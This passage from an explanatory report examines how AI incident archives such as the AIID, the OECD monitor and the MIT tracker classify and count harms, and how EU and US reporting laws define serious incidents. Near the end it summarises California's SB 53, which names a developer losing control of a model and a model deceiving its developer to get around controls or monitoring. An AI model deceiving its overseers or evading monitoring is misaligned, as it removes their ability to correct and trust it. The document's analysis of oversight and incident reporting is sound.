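| Researchers find a dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited | Issue | Hazard | Controversy, if there is a public dispute |
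| A secretive system causes a public backlash, but nobody can point to a harmful event | Issue, or excluded | Hazard, or excluded | Controversy |

Paeth and colleagues planned to align the AIID's "issue" category with the OECD's "hazard" category, and expected "hazard" to become the dominant term. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue". Changing the word alone would not make the categories match, because the OECD treats near misses as hazards and the AIID treats them as incidents.

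According to the OECD, its monitor uses a smaller language model to filter out events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and a larger one to classify the rest. The models then classify each news article about the event, and the event takes the most common label. If the models first label an event an incident but then classify two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. Whether the monitor records that anyone was harmed can therefore depend on how most journalists wrote about the event. The OECD's published account of the method gives no figure for how often the labels match a human editor's.

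### Tangible and intangible harm

Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 framework for CSET was an early attempt to make such judgements more consistent. After a year of classifying about 100 AIID incidents, CSET's annotators had found that they disagreed more about some harms than others. The framework therefore separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. If a child sees a violent video on YouTube and cries, an onlooker can see the video and the tears but not the harm, which might have occurred even if the child had not cried.

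Annotators agreed most often about deaths, partly because a death leaves little to interpret. With intangible harm, as in the case of the Scottish football camera, they had to decide whether anything bad enough to count had happened, and their answers depended partly on their own values and backgrounds. Hoffmann and Frase described this difference but did not quantify it.

Limiting an archive to physical harm would remove many arguments about whether harm occurred, but not those about whether AI caused it. In the lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide, for example, both sides accept that people died but dispute whether the chatbot contributed.

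For tangible harm, CSET's annotators recorded whether the harm had happened, had nearly happened or might happen in future. They did not make these distinctions for intangible harm, because the line was less clear and news reports often lacked the necessary detail. An article may show that a hiring tool disadvantaged women without showing that any particular woman lost a job because of it. CSET also had a looser rule about the victims of intangible harm. They did not have to be potentially identifiable individuals, as the rule for tangible harm required, but could be any group that annotators could describe, such as people whose names were associated with Black Americans and triggered more advertisements for criminal record checks.

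These changes made the scheme easier to apply, but they limit what its data can show. A count of its intangible harms includes both people who suffered discrimination and people who might have. Hoffmann and Frase chose the scheme's three categories of intangible harm partly because annotators could assess them with reasonable confidence from the reports. Some intangible harms are therefore easier to judge than others.

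### What an agreement figure means

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people choose the same label. This can be misleading, because people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect".

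Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case has the same answer. Suppose two annotators read 100 reports and decide whether each describes a harm. Both say yes to 90 of them, and each says yes to a different five of the other 10. They agree on 90% of the reports. But each says yes to 95% of the reports, so by chance they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which makes it look as if the annotators completely failed to agree.

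This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms. Two annotators checked samples of results from each stage of an automated analysis and judged most of them correct. Kappa was zero in some samples where one annotator gave the same answer every time, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. The researchers also reported the raw percentage and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, and both showed strong agreement. In the invented example above, AC1 would be about 0.89. A low kappa by itself is weak evidence that people cannot recognise a type of harm. An archive that publishes kappa should also publish the raw percentage and the number of times each person used each label.

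Even when the agreement figure is high, both annotators can be wrong. If they rely on the same mistaken news article, they will agree about something that did not happen.

### How often people agree

The available figures come from small studies that used different measures, so they cannot be ranked against each other. In December 2024, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* reported a test of a classification scheme for AI security incidents, in which three of the researchers tagged the same five incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags coders share divided by the total number of different tags they use. They disagreed most about harm, perhaps partly because two of them knew much less about that subject than the third. When ChatGPT did the task, its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55.

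A larger test came in October 2026 with *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), in which coders classified 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement, measured on a random sample of 150, was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed. Critics of a broad definition might expect the reverse. Coders working from public reports can often tell what happened to a child more easily than what went wrong inside the software.

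Engineers with better information about causes can label failures much more consistently. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how engineers sorted 156 failures of running AI services into four kinds of root cause. They first tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the cases and revised it where they disagreed. When they later relabelled 31 cases, the new labels matched the old ones about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. This suggests that good records, a few clear categories and a tested rulebook can greatly improve consistency. But these were technical faults, so the result does not show that anyone could judge harms to people, such as distress, as consistently.

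The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) has the most relevant figures for severity. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the AIID's reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of 10 types of harm in each. They also judged each incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act. They could use only the reports, not their own knowledge of the cases.

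The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa that squares the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. The reviewers' agreement was 0.31 for severity of harm, which is only "fair", and 0.56 for the EU risk level.

The figure of 0.31 is low, but it combines all the types of harm, so it cannot show whether the reviewers disagreed more about discrimination than about injury. It is therefore not evidence against recording intangible harm in particular. The sample of ten incidents is also very small. Most incidents involve only some of the 10 types of harm, so many ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale, which could have lowered kappa for the reason explained above.

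None of these studies measured agreement on whether to admit a case, the decision that matters most for an archive's scope. Their coders labelled cases that somebody had already selected. The AIID could measure this agreement fairly easily by giving two editors the same few hundred submissions, asking each to sort them into incidents, issues and rejections, and publishing the results by type of harm.

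### How well language models do

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool behind the MIT tracker as a proof of concept. The June 2026 study tested whether language models could match human reviewers. The two reviewers rated the 10 incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one answer for each rating. The researchers then compared the answers of eight language models with the agreed ones.

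Several models matched the agreed answers on severity at least as well as the two reviewers had originally matched each other. They did worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero. The researchers asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations for their ratings and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the human level of agreement on all five classification schemes. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

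The improvement suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the earlier disagreement. But the researchers wrote and tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents, so the final result may be too optimistic. They plan to set aside fresh cases for later checks. The comparison probably also favours the models, because an answer two people reach after discussion should contain fewer slips than either person's first attempt. For severity, the models only had to match an agreement of 0.31 between the reviewers.

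The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tracker agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat its trends as indicative. Psychological harm is one of three types that the tracker's makers added to the original 10, so the June study apparently did not test it. Anyone using the tracker to study wellbeing harm should check a sample of its ratings by hand.

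### One report, several sets of labels

Because McGregor left taxonomies to outside groups, the AIID can store each report once and keep several sets of labels for it. The archive hosts CSET's scheme for harms, another for goals, methods and technical failures, and MIT's schemes for risks and causes. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently before others review their work. The archive has separate pages for individual annotators' versions of the scheme, so readers need not rely on a single merged classification.

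The AIID's entry for a formula that estimates kidney function shows why this is useful. Doctors used the formula for decades, and its adjustment for race underestimated the risk to African American patients. Hoffmann and Frase agree that the formula is directly linked to harm, but they do not count it as an AI harm because they do not consider it to be AI. A researcher who shares their view can leave the entry out, and one studying biased medical algorithms can keep it, without having to persuade the AIID's editors to change it.

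The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets conditions for new classification schemes. The people who apply a scheme should have relevant expertise, and its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes. The scheme should also avoid political bias and describe incidents without blaming anyone. The last condition may be hard to meet for fairness harm, because calling a decision discriminatory usually implies that someone did wrong. A scheme could get closer to neutrality by recording the kind of fairness at issue, such as unequal error rates, and who made the complaint.

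The bigger weakness is that labelling incidents takes a lot of work. By 2024, CSET's annotators had classified 214 of the archive's more than 750 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no scheme hosted by the AIID covered the whole archive. A reader who filters by one of these schemes may therefore miss a relevant case because nobody has labelled it. A language model can label every incident, as in the MIT tracker, but then that model's tendencies affect every entry. Running two models from different developers and having a person review their disagreements would reduce that risk at little extra cost.

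### Whether to exclude a harm when people disagree

Low agreement has several causes, and most have a better remedy than excluding the harm. If the reports lack facts, an editor can mark the answer unknown. If the instructions are vague, the archive can rewrite them, which helped in both the MIT study and the study of service failures. If the coders are inexperienced, the archive can train them. When people have all the facts and still disagree about what is fair, the archive can keep both answers.

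Excluding everything people disagree about would also remove much more than intangible harm. In the study of incidents involving children, coders agreed less about how systems had failed than about the harm, so the same rule would remove descriptions of the failures, and few people would want a failure record without them. An archive accepts uncertain causes because a possible cause can still help an engineer. Recording a possible harm to someone's mental health can be useful for the same reason.

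Some classification schemes already record uncertainty. The one for goals, methods and failures does so for technical causes. *AI Harmonics* (2025) describes similar labels for AIAAIC's data. Annotators mark each harm as "actual" or "potential", and the record includes who made the judgement and any comments. CSET could not reliably distinguish actual from potential harm when the harm was intangible, so an archive probably needs a third label, "unclear". Without it, annotators have to guess, and readers can't tell the guesses from findings.

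Editors should not admit every case just because they can label it. McGregor and colleagues explained in 2022 that most of the AIID's decisions depended on whether someone was alleging a harm. That is a good rule for cases like the football camera. If the referee had complained of humiliation, an editor could record his complaint and mark the harm as uncertain, but without a complaint from anyone, the editor would only be guessing how the referee felt.

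Exclusion is easier to justify when a label has legal consequences. A company that can be fined for failing to report an incident needs to know beforehand what counts, and a definition that experts apply inconsistently would be unfair to it. A public archive doesn't require anyone to report, so it can tolerate more disagreement as long as readers can see where the disagreement is.

Any totals should also show the disagreement. Suppose two annotators look for psychological harm in 100 entries. Both find it in 30, and only one finds it in another 20. The archive should report a range of 30 to 50, since either number alone would hide the disagreement, and let readers open the 20 disputed entries to judge for themselves.

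## What the counts show under different definitions

The rules for building an archive can change its total much more than disputed labels, which can have a modest effect. By late 2026 the OECD's monitor held more than ten times as many entries as the AIID. Both cover almost every type of harm and rely mainly on the news, so the gap comes largely from how they collect and sort similar material.

### Why the totals differ

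The OECD monitor is larger than the AIID partly because the two use different definitions. In spring 2026, hazards made up 37% of the monitor's entries, while the AIID leaves issues out of its incident total. Even without hazards, the monitor was six times as large as the AIID, which then held 1,460 incidents.

How incidents are selected explains more of the difference between the counts. According to the OECD, a commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI, and language models keep between 10 and 30 of them (the OECD gives both figures). The AIID relies on people to send in reports. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors had come across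 an article and passed it on, so the AIID's total depends heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

The OECD's software also counts some events more than once. It collects articles for four days after an event, and a later article is likely to become a separate entry. News about AI harm often arrives much later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for the AIID's self-driving incidents. A crash that led to an investigation and then a lawsuit could appear three times in the OECD's monitor and once in the AIID.

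The software also applies a looser definition of an event. One entry in the OECD's monitor is about a study that found shopping chatbots had sent people to fake websites. The software labelled it an incident because the harm was already occurring. An AIID editor would probably file such a study as an issue.

Harm to workers is a good test because the OECD's monitor and the AIID are both meant to cover it. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the monitor for American incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600. Ledford found only 57 in the whole AIID, which then held 721 incidents. The monitor marked 35% of its 600 as future threats, but excluding those still leaves about 390. Ledford also chose the AIID cases by hand and excluded speculation, while the OECD's software applied the label "workers" to anyone from a warehouse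 picker to an AI engineer under pressure.

Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC combined. The AIID's numbering stood at 1618 at the end of July, so more than a thousand of those incidents must have come from AIAAIC. Some are probably there because AIAAIC covers ordinary algorithms and automation.

### How the totals have changed

The AIID is growing faster. It grew from 721 incidents in August 2024 to 1,200 in October 2025, or about 33 a month. Atherton reported 108 new incident numbers for the three months to January 2026, then 109 for the next three and 148 for May to July. The numbering then rose by about 218 in less than four months. These figures count incidents by when editors added them, which may be long after they happened. One of the 108, for example, dated from 2020.

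The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), reports that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share caused by systems that were not capable or robust enough fell over the same period. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents.

The share of incidents that are failures can fall even as the number of failures rises. If failures rise from 60 incidents out of 100 to 80 out of 200, their share drops from 60% to 40%. An engineer who read only the percentages might conclude that AI had become more reliable, when the share had dropped because many scams were added to the archive.

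### What a narrower record would keep

By June 2026 the tracker covered 1,498 incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) breaks these down by kind of risk. Malicious actors account for 567 incidents (38%), failures and limitations of AI systems for 314 (21%), and discrimination and toxic content for 243 (16%). Misinformation follows with 196, then privacy and security with 112. Only 42 concern people's interaction with AI, such as unsafe reliance on it, and 24 concern socioeconomic and environmental harm.

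The choice of archive affects these shares. When Allmendinger and colleagues classified their 9,001 incidents from all three archives, the share for malicious actors rose to 43% and the share for system failures fell to 13%.

The tracker's severity ratings for each type of harm are more useful than risk categories for deciding which incidents a physical-safety record would keep. Risk categories cannot show this because they describe how harm arises rather than what the victim suffers. A failed system, for example, may break someone's leg or reject a loan application. The severity ratings run from 1 (negligible, which includes no reported harm) to 5 (catastrophic), though a few 0s also appear in the data.

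Giudici and colleagues do not list how many incidents received each rating for every harm. They do publish a summary score for each, and its formula makes it possible to recover the average rating:

average rating = 6 × score − 0.5

For direct physical harm the score is 0.273, so the average rating is about 1.14, or 0.14 above negligible. Each incident rated above negligible is 1 to 4 points above it, so the share of such incidents must lie between 0.14 ÷ 4 and 0.14, or roughly 3% to 14%. The table applies the same calculation to each type of direct harm, ignoring the rare zeros.

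| Type of direct harm | Average rating | Share rated above negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or malicious content | 1.65 | 16–65% |
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 10–40% |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 9–37% |
| Financial | 1.34 | 22% |
| Differential treatment | 1.33 | 8–33% |
| Democracy | 1.14 | 4–14% |
| Physical | 1.14 | 3–14% |
| Property | 1.06 | 1–6% |
| Infrastructure | 1.01 | under 1% |
| Environmental | 1.00 | close to 0% |

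Giudici and colleagues report a rating of 1 for 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents, so the financial figure is exact apart from any ratings of zero. It falls within the 8% to 34% range that the calculation would otherwise give.

A record of death, injury, and damage to property or the environment would keep at most about 20% of the tracker's incidents, even if no incident caused both injury and property damage. The true share is probably much lower, since a death adds several points to the total. The tracker also rates harm that the language model inferred from an incident's description, and by those ratings the maximum is about 24%.

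A severity threshold would exclude more incidents within each type of harm. The tracker calls a rating of 4 severe. At most about 5% of incidents reached that level for direct physical harm, and the upper limit for direct financial harm is about the same. Ten incidents, or 0.7%, received the top rating for financial harm. The upper limits are much higher for other harms (13% for civil rights, for example), and the scores do not show which severe ratings belong to the same incident. The scores therefore cannot be used to calculate how many incidents a record of severe harm of every type would include.

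The rows of the table cannot be added together, because an incident that causes several kinds of harm is counted in several rows. This overlap seems to be growing. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported that the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

The ten types above also omit psychological harm, which the tracker added later. An older set of labels in the AI Incident Database gives a rough idea of what the ten types miss. It records harm to social or political systems in 19 incidents, psychological harm in 18, physical harm in 17, harm to civil liberties in 16 and financial harm in 12. A record limited to physical safety would have kept the 17 incidents of physical harm and left out the 18 of psychological harm, except any that involved both.

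Severity ratings are also uncertain, because two human reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on them. A number calculated from the ratings can mislead even if every rating is right. Giudici and colleagues rank the ten harms by how unevenly incidents spread across severity levels. Environmental harm comes first because nearly every incident is rated negligible for it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had earlier found only one incident with direct environmental damage above that level. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not mean severe or common harm, yet they suggest that the ranking could help identify priorities. Regulators who took the ranking at face value would start with environmental harm, which the archive barely contains.

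### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose a product harms 100 people in one year and 150 in the next, while its users grow from 1 million to 3 million. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 100 per million users to 50, so each user is half as likely to be harmed.

An archive adds a further complication, because it holds only the harms that somebody reports. Its count is the product of three numbers:

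recorded harms = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

If the archive learns of 10% of the harms in the first year and 20% in the second, its count goes from 10 to 30. To anyone looking only at the archive, harm would seem to triple in a year when the product became twice as safe per user. The archive would not show the growth in users or the increase in reporting.

This kind of mistake can spread quickly. In February 2026, Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. Atherton had been describing the largest group among 108 new entries. The claim may well be true, but the entries could not establish it because they had no denominator.

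Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products for which outsiders can estimate an incident rate, because the American road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them involving property damage rather than injury. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk to American standards officials, McGregor (2026) proposed asking whether AI in general is becoming safer "on a 'miles traveled basis'".

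Even that rate is incomplete because it doesn't subtract the crashes that self-driving taxis prevented. These taxis often replace human drivers who might also have crashed.

### A method for estimating the missing numbers

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to ask McGregor's question about other products. An analyst first writes a precise question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" For self-driving cars, the opportunity for harm is a mile driven on a public road, and the risk event is a crash that causes injury or property damage. Writing both down keeps the analyst from comparing crashes in one year with deaths in the next.

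The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as surveys and company figures. Incident archives supply a minimum for harm.
- Tier 3 relies on experts to suggest a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is to give no estimate, either because the experts cannot agree or because their range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

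Dividing harm by exposure gives the rate. The directions of the rate and of exposure then place the case in one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

A case with no reliable direction is "unclassifiable". The names are easy to misread, since total harm can grow in a "mitigating" case if enough new people start using the product. "Concentrating" means fewer people face the danger but each faces more of it.

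Because the estimates are rough, the analyst gives each one an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws many possible values from these ranges and counts how often each category comes up. The method then moves some weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws show different directions for a trend.

### Chatbots and self-harm

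In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where American users sought support. Their AIID search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

A language model also estimated how many cases of harm each entry described. The total rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that were not about individual people. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

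The OECD's monitor had a similar problem. It produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A reader who relied on the raw matches would have reported nearly ten times as much harm in 2025, when there were only two more cases.

Since neither archive could support an estimate, Mengesha and colleagues built one from company figures and web traffic data. They estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

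OpenAI had also published comparisons of how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that about 60% of answers were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying the two sets of figures gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

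Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, and the share of relevant conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. The classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the method gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

The result is less certain than its decimal places imply. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad answers, so the fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues then assumed that every competitor had improved at the same rate. Their figures also don't distinguish between ages, though many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, some of whom used character chatbots that tend to agree with them. The average could have improved while the danger to those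 users grew.

The absolute numbers are even less reliable. OpenAI had tested its models on especially challenging conversations, so applying the results to every conversation with signs of suicidal intent probably overstates the number of bad answers. The 4 million "harms" are undesired answers, and the study does not estimate how many people hurt themselves.

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify wrongful arrests after face recognition errors, because nobody has a full count of police searches. They also could not classify cyberattacks against large financial firms or deepfake investment scams, because attackers do not report their failures. For self-driving cars, their method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The difference comes mainly from the available data rather than from whether the harm is physical. Crashes have a rate because a regulator requires reports and companies publish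 mileage. Police forces could make wrongful arrests just as measurable by publishing their searches and the arrests that followed.

### What the archives miss

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm must pass through before it reaches an archive. Somebody must notice the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record of it and tell someone who will report it. The archive must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. Because the chances at each stage multiply, 53% of harms reach the archive if each stage has a 90% pass rate, but fewer than 2% do if the rate is 50%.

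A fatal crash involving a self-driving car has a good chance of getting through every stage of being recorded. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not widely spoken. The applicants know only that the lender refused them. Nobody has the money to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern. Such a case might never reach an archive, however broadly the archive defined harm.

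The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its severity scale does not cover harm that builds up across many incidents, such as job losses from automation. The tracker's count of 24 socioeconomic and environmental incidents is therefore not evidence that AI has caused little unemployment.

The AIID can also miss incidents because it relies heavily on English-language reports. The OECD's monitor draws on news from many countries but counts only events that a news outlet has reported. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that all these archives overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world. News coverage also favours some occupations. Ledford found that the OECD's worker incidents clustered in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn attention to generative AI. News outlets are less likely to report on an algorithm cutting night-shift workers' hours.

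Fraud is the largest category in the AIID, but the archive misses most of that too. Mengesha and colleagues cite older American surveys suggesting that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation. In 2025 the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, about 4,400 of which mentioned AI. The AIID had 21 entries for deepfake investment scams that year.

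### Which conclusions survive

Reporting bias does not undermine the finding that a harm exists. Archives can also give a minimum number of victims if someone first removes duplicates and composite stories. Without that step, the count in the self-harm study, which jumped from two to at least 10,014, would look like a minimum number of victims.

Limiting the tracker to direct physical harm would remove at least four-fifths of its incidents. Incidents that reporters missed don't affect this figure, because it describes only what is in the archive. Errors in the severity ratings could change it, but they would have to be large and mostly in one direction to overturn the conclusion that the narrower definition removes most incidents.

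Counts show trends reliably only if reporting stays fairly steady. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. Stable bias is a reasonable assumption for compulsory crash reports but a poor one for suicides linked to chatbots, because journalists began looking for those cases after the first lawsuits. An empty category also does not show that a product is safe. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which examined the groups harmed in incidents recorded in the AIID, cautions that its results do not represent AI harm in general.

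The ranking of harms by frequency depends on what counts as an incident. The tracker shows far more fraud than physical damage, but the AIID held only 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, while American companies filed 1,021 crash reports in 2025 alone. If the AIID added each of those crashes as an incident, they would outnumber the scams, and the archive would appear to show that AI mainly causes minor vehicle damage.

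## What reporting laws catch and miss

The American crash reports exist because a regulator requires companies to file them. A legal duty to report can reveal events that no journalist would cover, including most crashes of self-driving cars. But companies report only what fits the definition of a reportable crash, so a change to the definition can look like a change in how often crashes happen.

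### How a new threshold changed the crash data

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. In June 2025 it relaxed the requirement to concentrate on serious crashes and cut paperwork. Operators of self-driving cars, who previously had to report even trivial scrapes, can now leave out a minor crash if it probably caused less than $1,000 of damage. Makers of driver-assistance systems, which a human driver has to supervise, no longer have to report a crash merely because the car was towed away.

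The rule changed midway through the period that Mengesha and colleagues studied, over which they estimated that reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. At the 2024 rate, the cars' 187 million miles in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 reports, but companies filed 1,021. Some of the difference of about 740 may be scrapes that companies no longer had to report. The new rule probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because to do so it would have had to remove more than half of the reports due after mid-June.

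Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those that injured someone or set off an airbag. But they can't recover the scrapes that went unreported, so they can no longer tell from the data whether the cars are getting better at avoiding the smallest collisions. Compulsory reporting is more consistent than press coverage only while the regulator keeps the reporting threshold the same.

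### The EU's "serious incident"

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition of any reporting law discussed here. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
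- (c) a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious damage to property or to the environment.

Clause (c) puts discrimination under the same reporting duty as death and injury. Wei and Heim contrast this with recent American policy documents, which have tended to treat safety and rights separately.

Under *Article 73* of the act, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that developed it) must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider has 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. It has two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful harm to people's collective interests across several countries. It can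 send an incomplete report and finish it later. When a report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must pass it to the public bodies that protect those rights.

The act required the European Commission to explain these terms by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The guidance still appears to be a draft, and a few of its examples are blank.

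The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* uses a form of the but-for test and counts indirect harm, such as when someone is refused a loan after a system wrongly marks them as unreliable. It treats psychological illness as serious harm to health if it stops a person from carrying on significant activities, including day-to-day functioning. Some wellbeing harm is therefore reportable, but humiliation or distress short of illness is reportable only if it also involves a breach of rights.

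Clause (c) does not contain the word "serious", but the draft would limit it to serious infringements. An infringement would be reportable only if it significantly interferes with protected rights "on a large scale", because otherwise authorities could receive many reports that need no action. The draft's examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

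The AIID does almost the reverse. It would accept one wrongful arrest after a face recognition error as an incident and file a study of unequal error rates as an issue. Under the draft guidance, the unequal error rates are the clearer case for a report, while a single arrest might not reach the required scale. The two kinds of record could complement each other if the public could see the reports to authorities.

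Under the EU wording, a company can report a death without conceding that it broke any law, but clause (c) applies only if somebody has infringed a legal obligation. A provider therefore has to conclude that its product led to unlawful treatment before it knows that it has something to report, and many will think a court should decide that.

For some providers, Article 73 of the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. This limit applies to medical devices, and to systems for uses such as credit assessment if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider. If a hospital's diagnostic software injured a patient, its provider would report the injury to the medical device regulator as before. The AI Act would require a further report only if, for instance, the software treated patients of one ethnic group unlawfully. The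 legislators evidently thought that existing reporting systems recorded injuries well enough and that nobody was collecting reports of rights breaches.

### When the European duties apply

The reporting duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the act's general start date. A few days earlier, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out what their providers must do. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

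The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 itself, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems do not yet apply, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027. Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, except that providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in 2027 and use it unchanged for years without the provider having to report discrimination.

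Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

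The AI Office will also receive some reports about high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives the Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Faults that appear in several countries should be easier to spot because one office will hold all the reports about such a product.

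### California, New York and the "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power. Sidhu and colleagues set out its definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
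2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

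The fourth part is the only one that applies before anyone is hurt, but it is hard to satisfy because the developer has to discover the deception and judge that it shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

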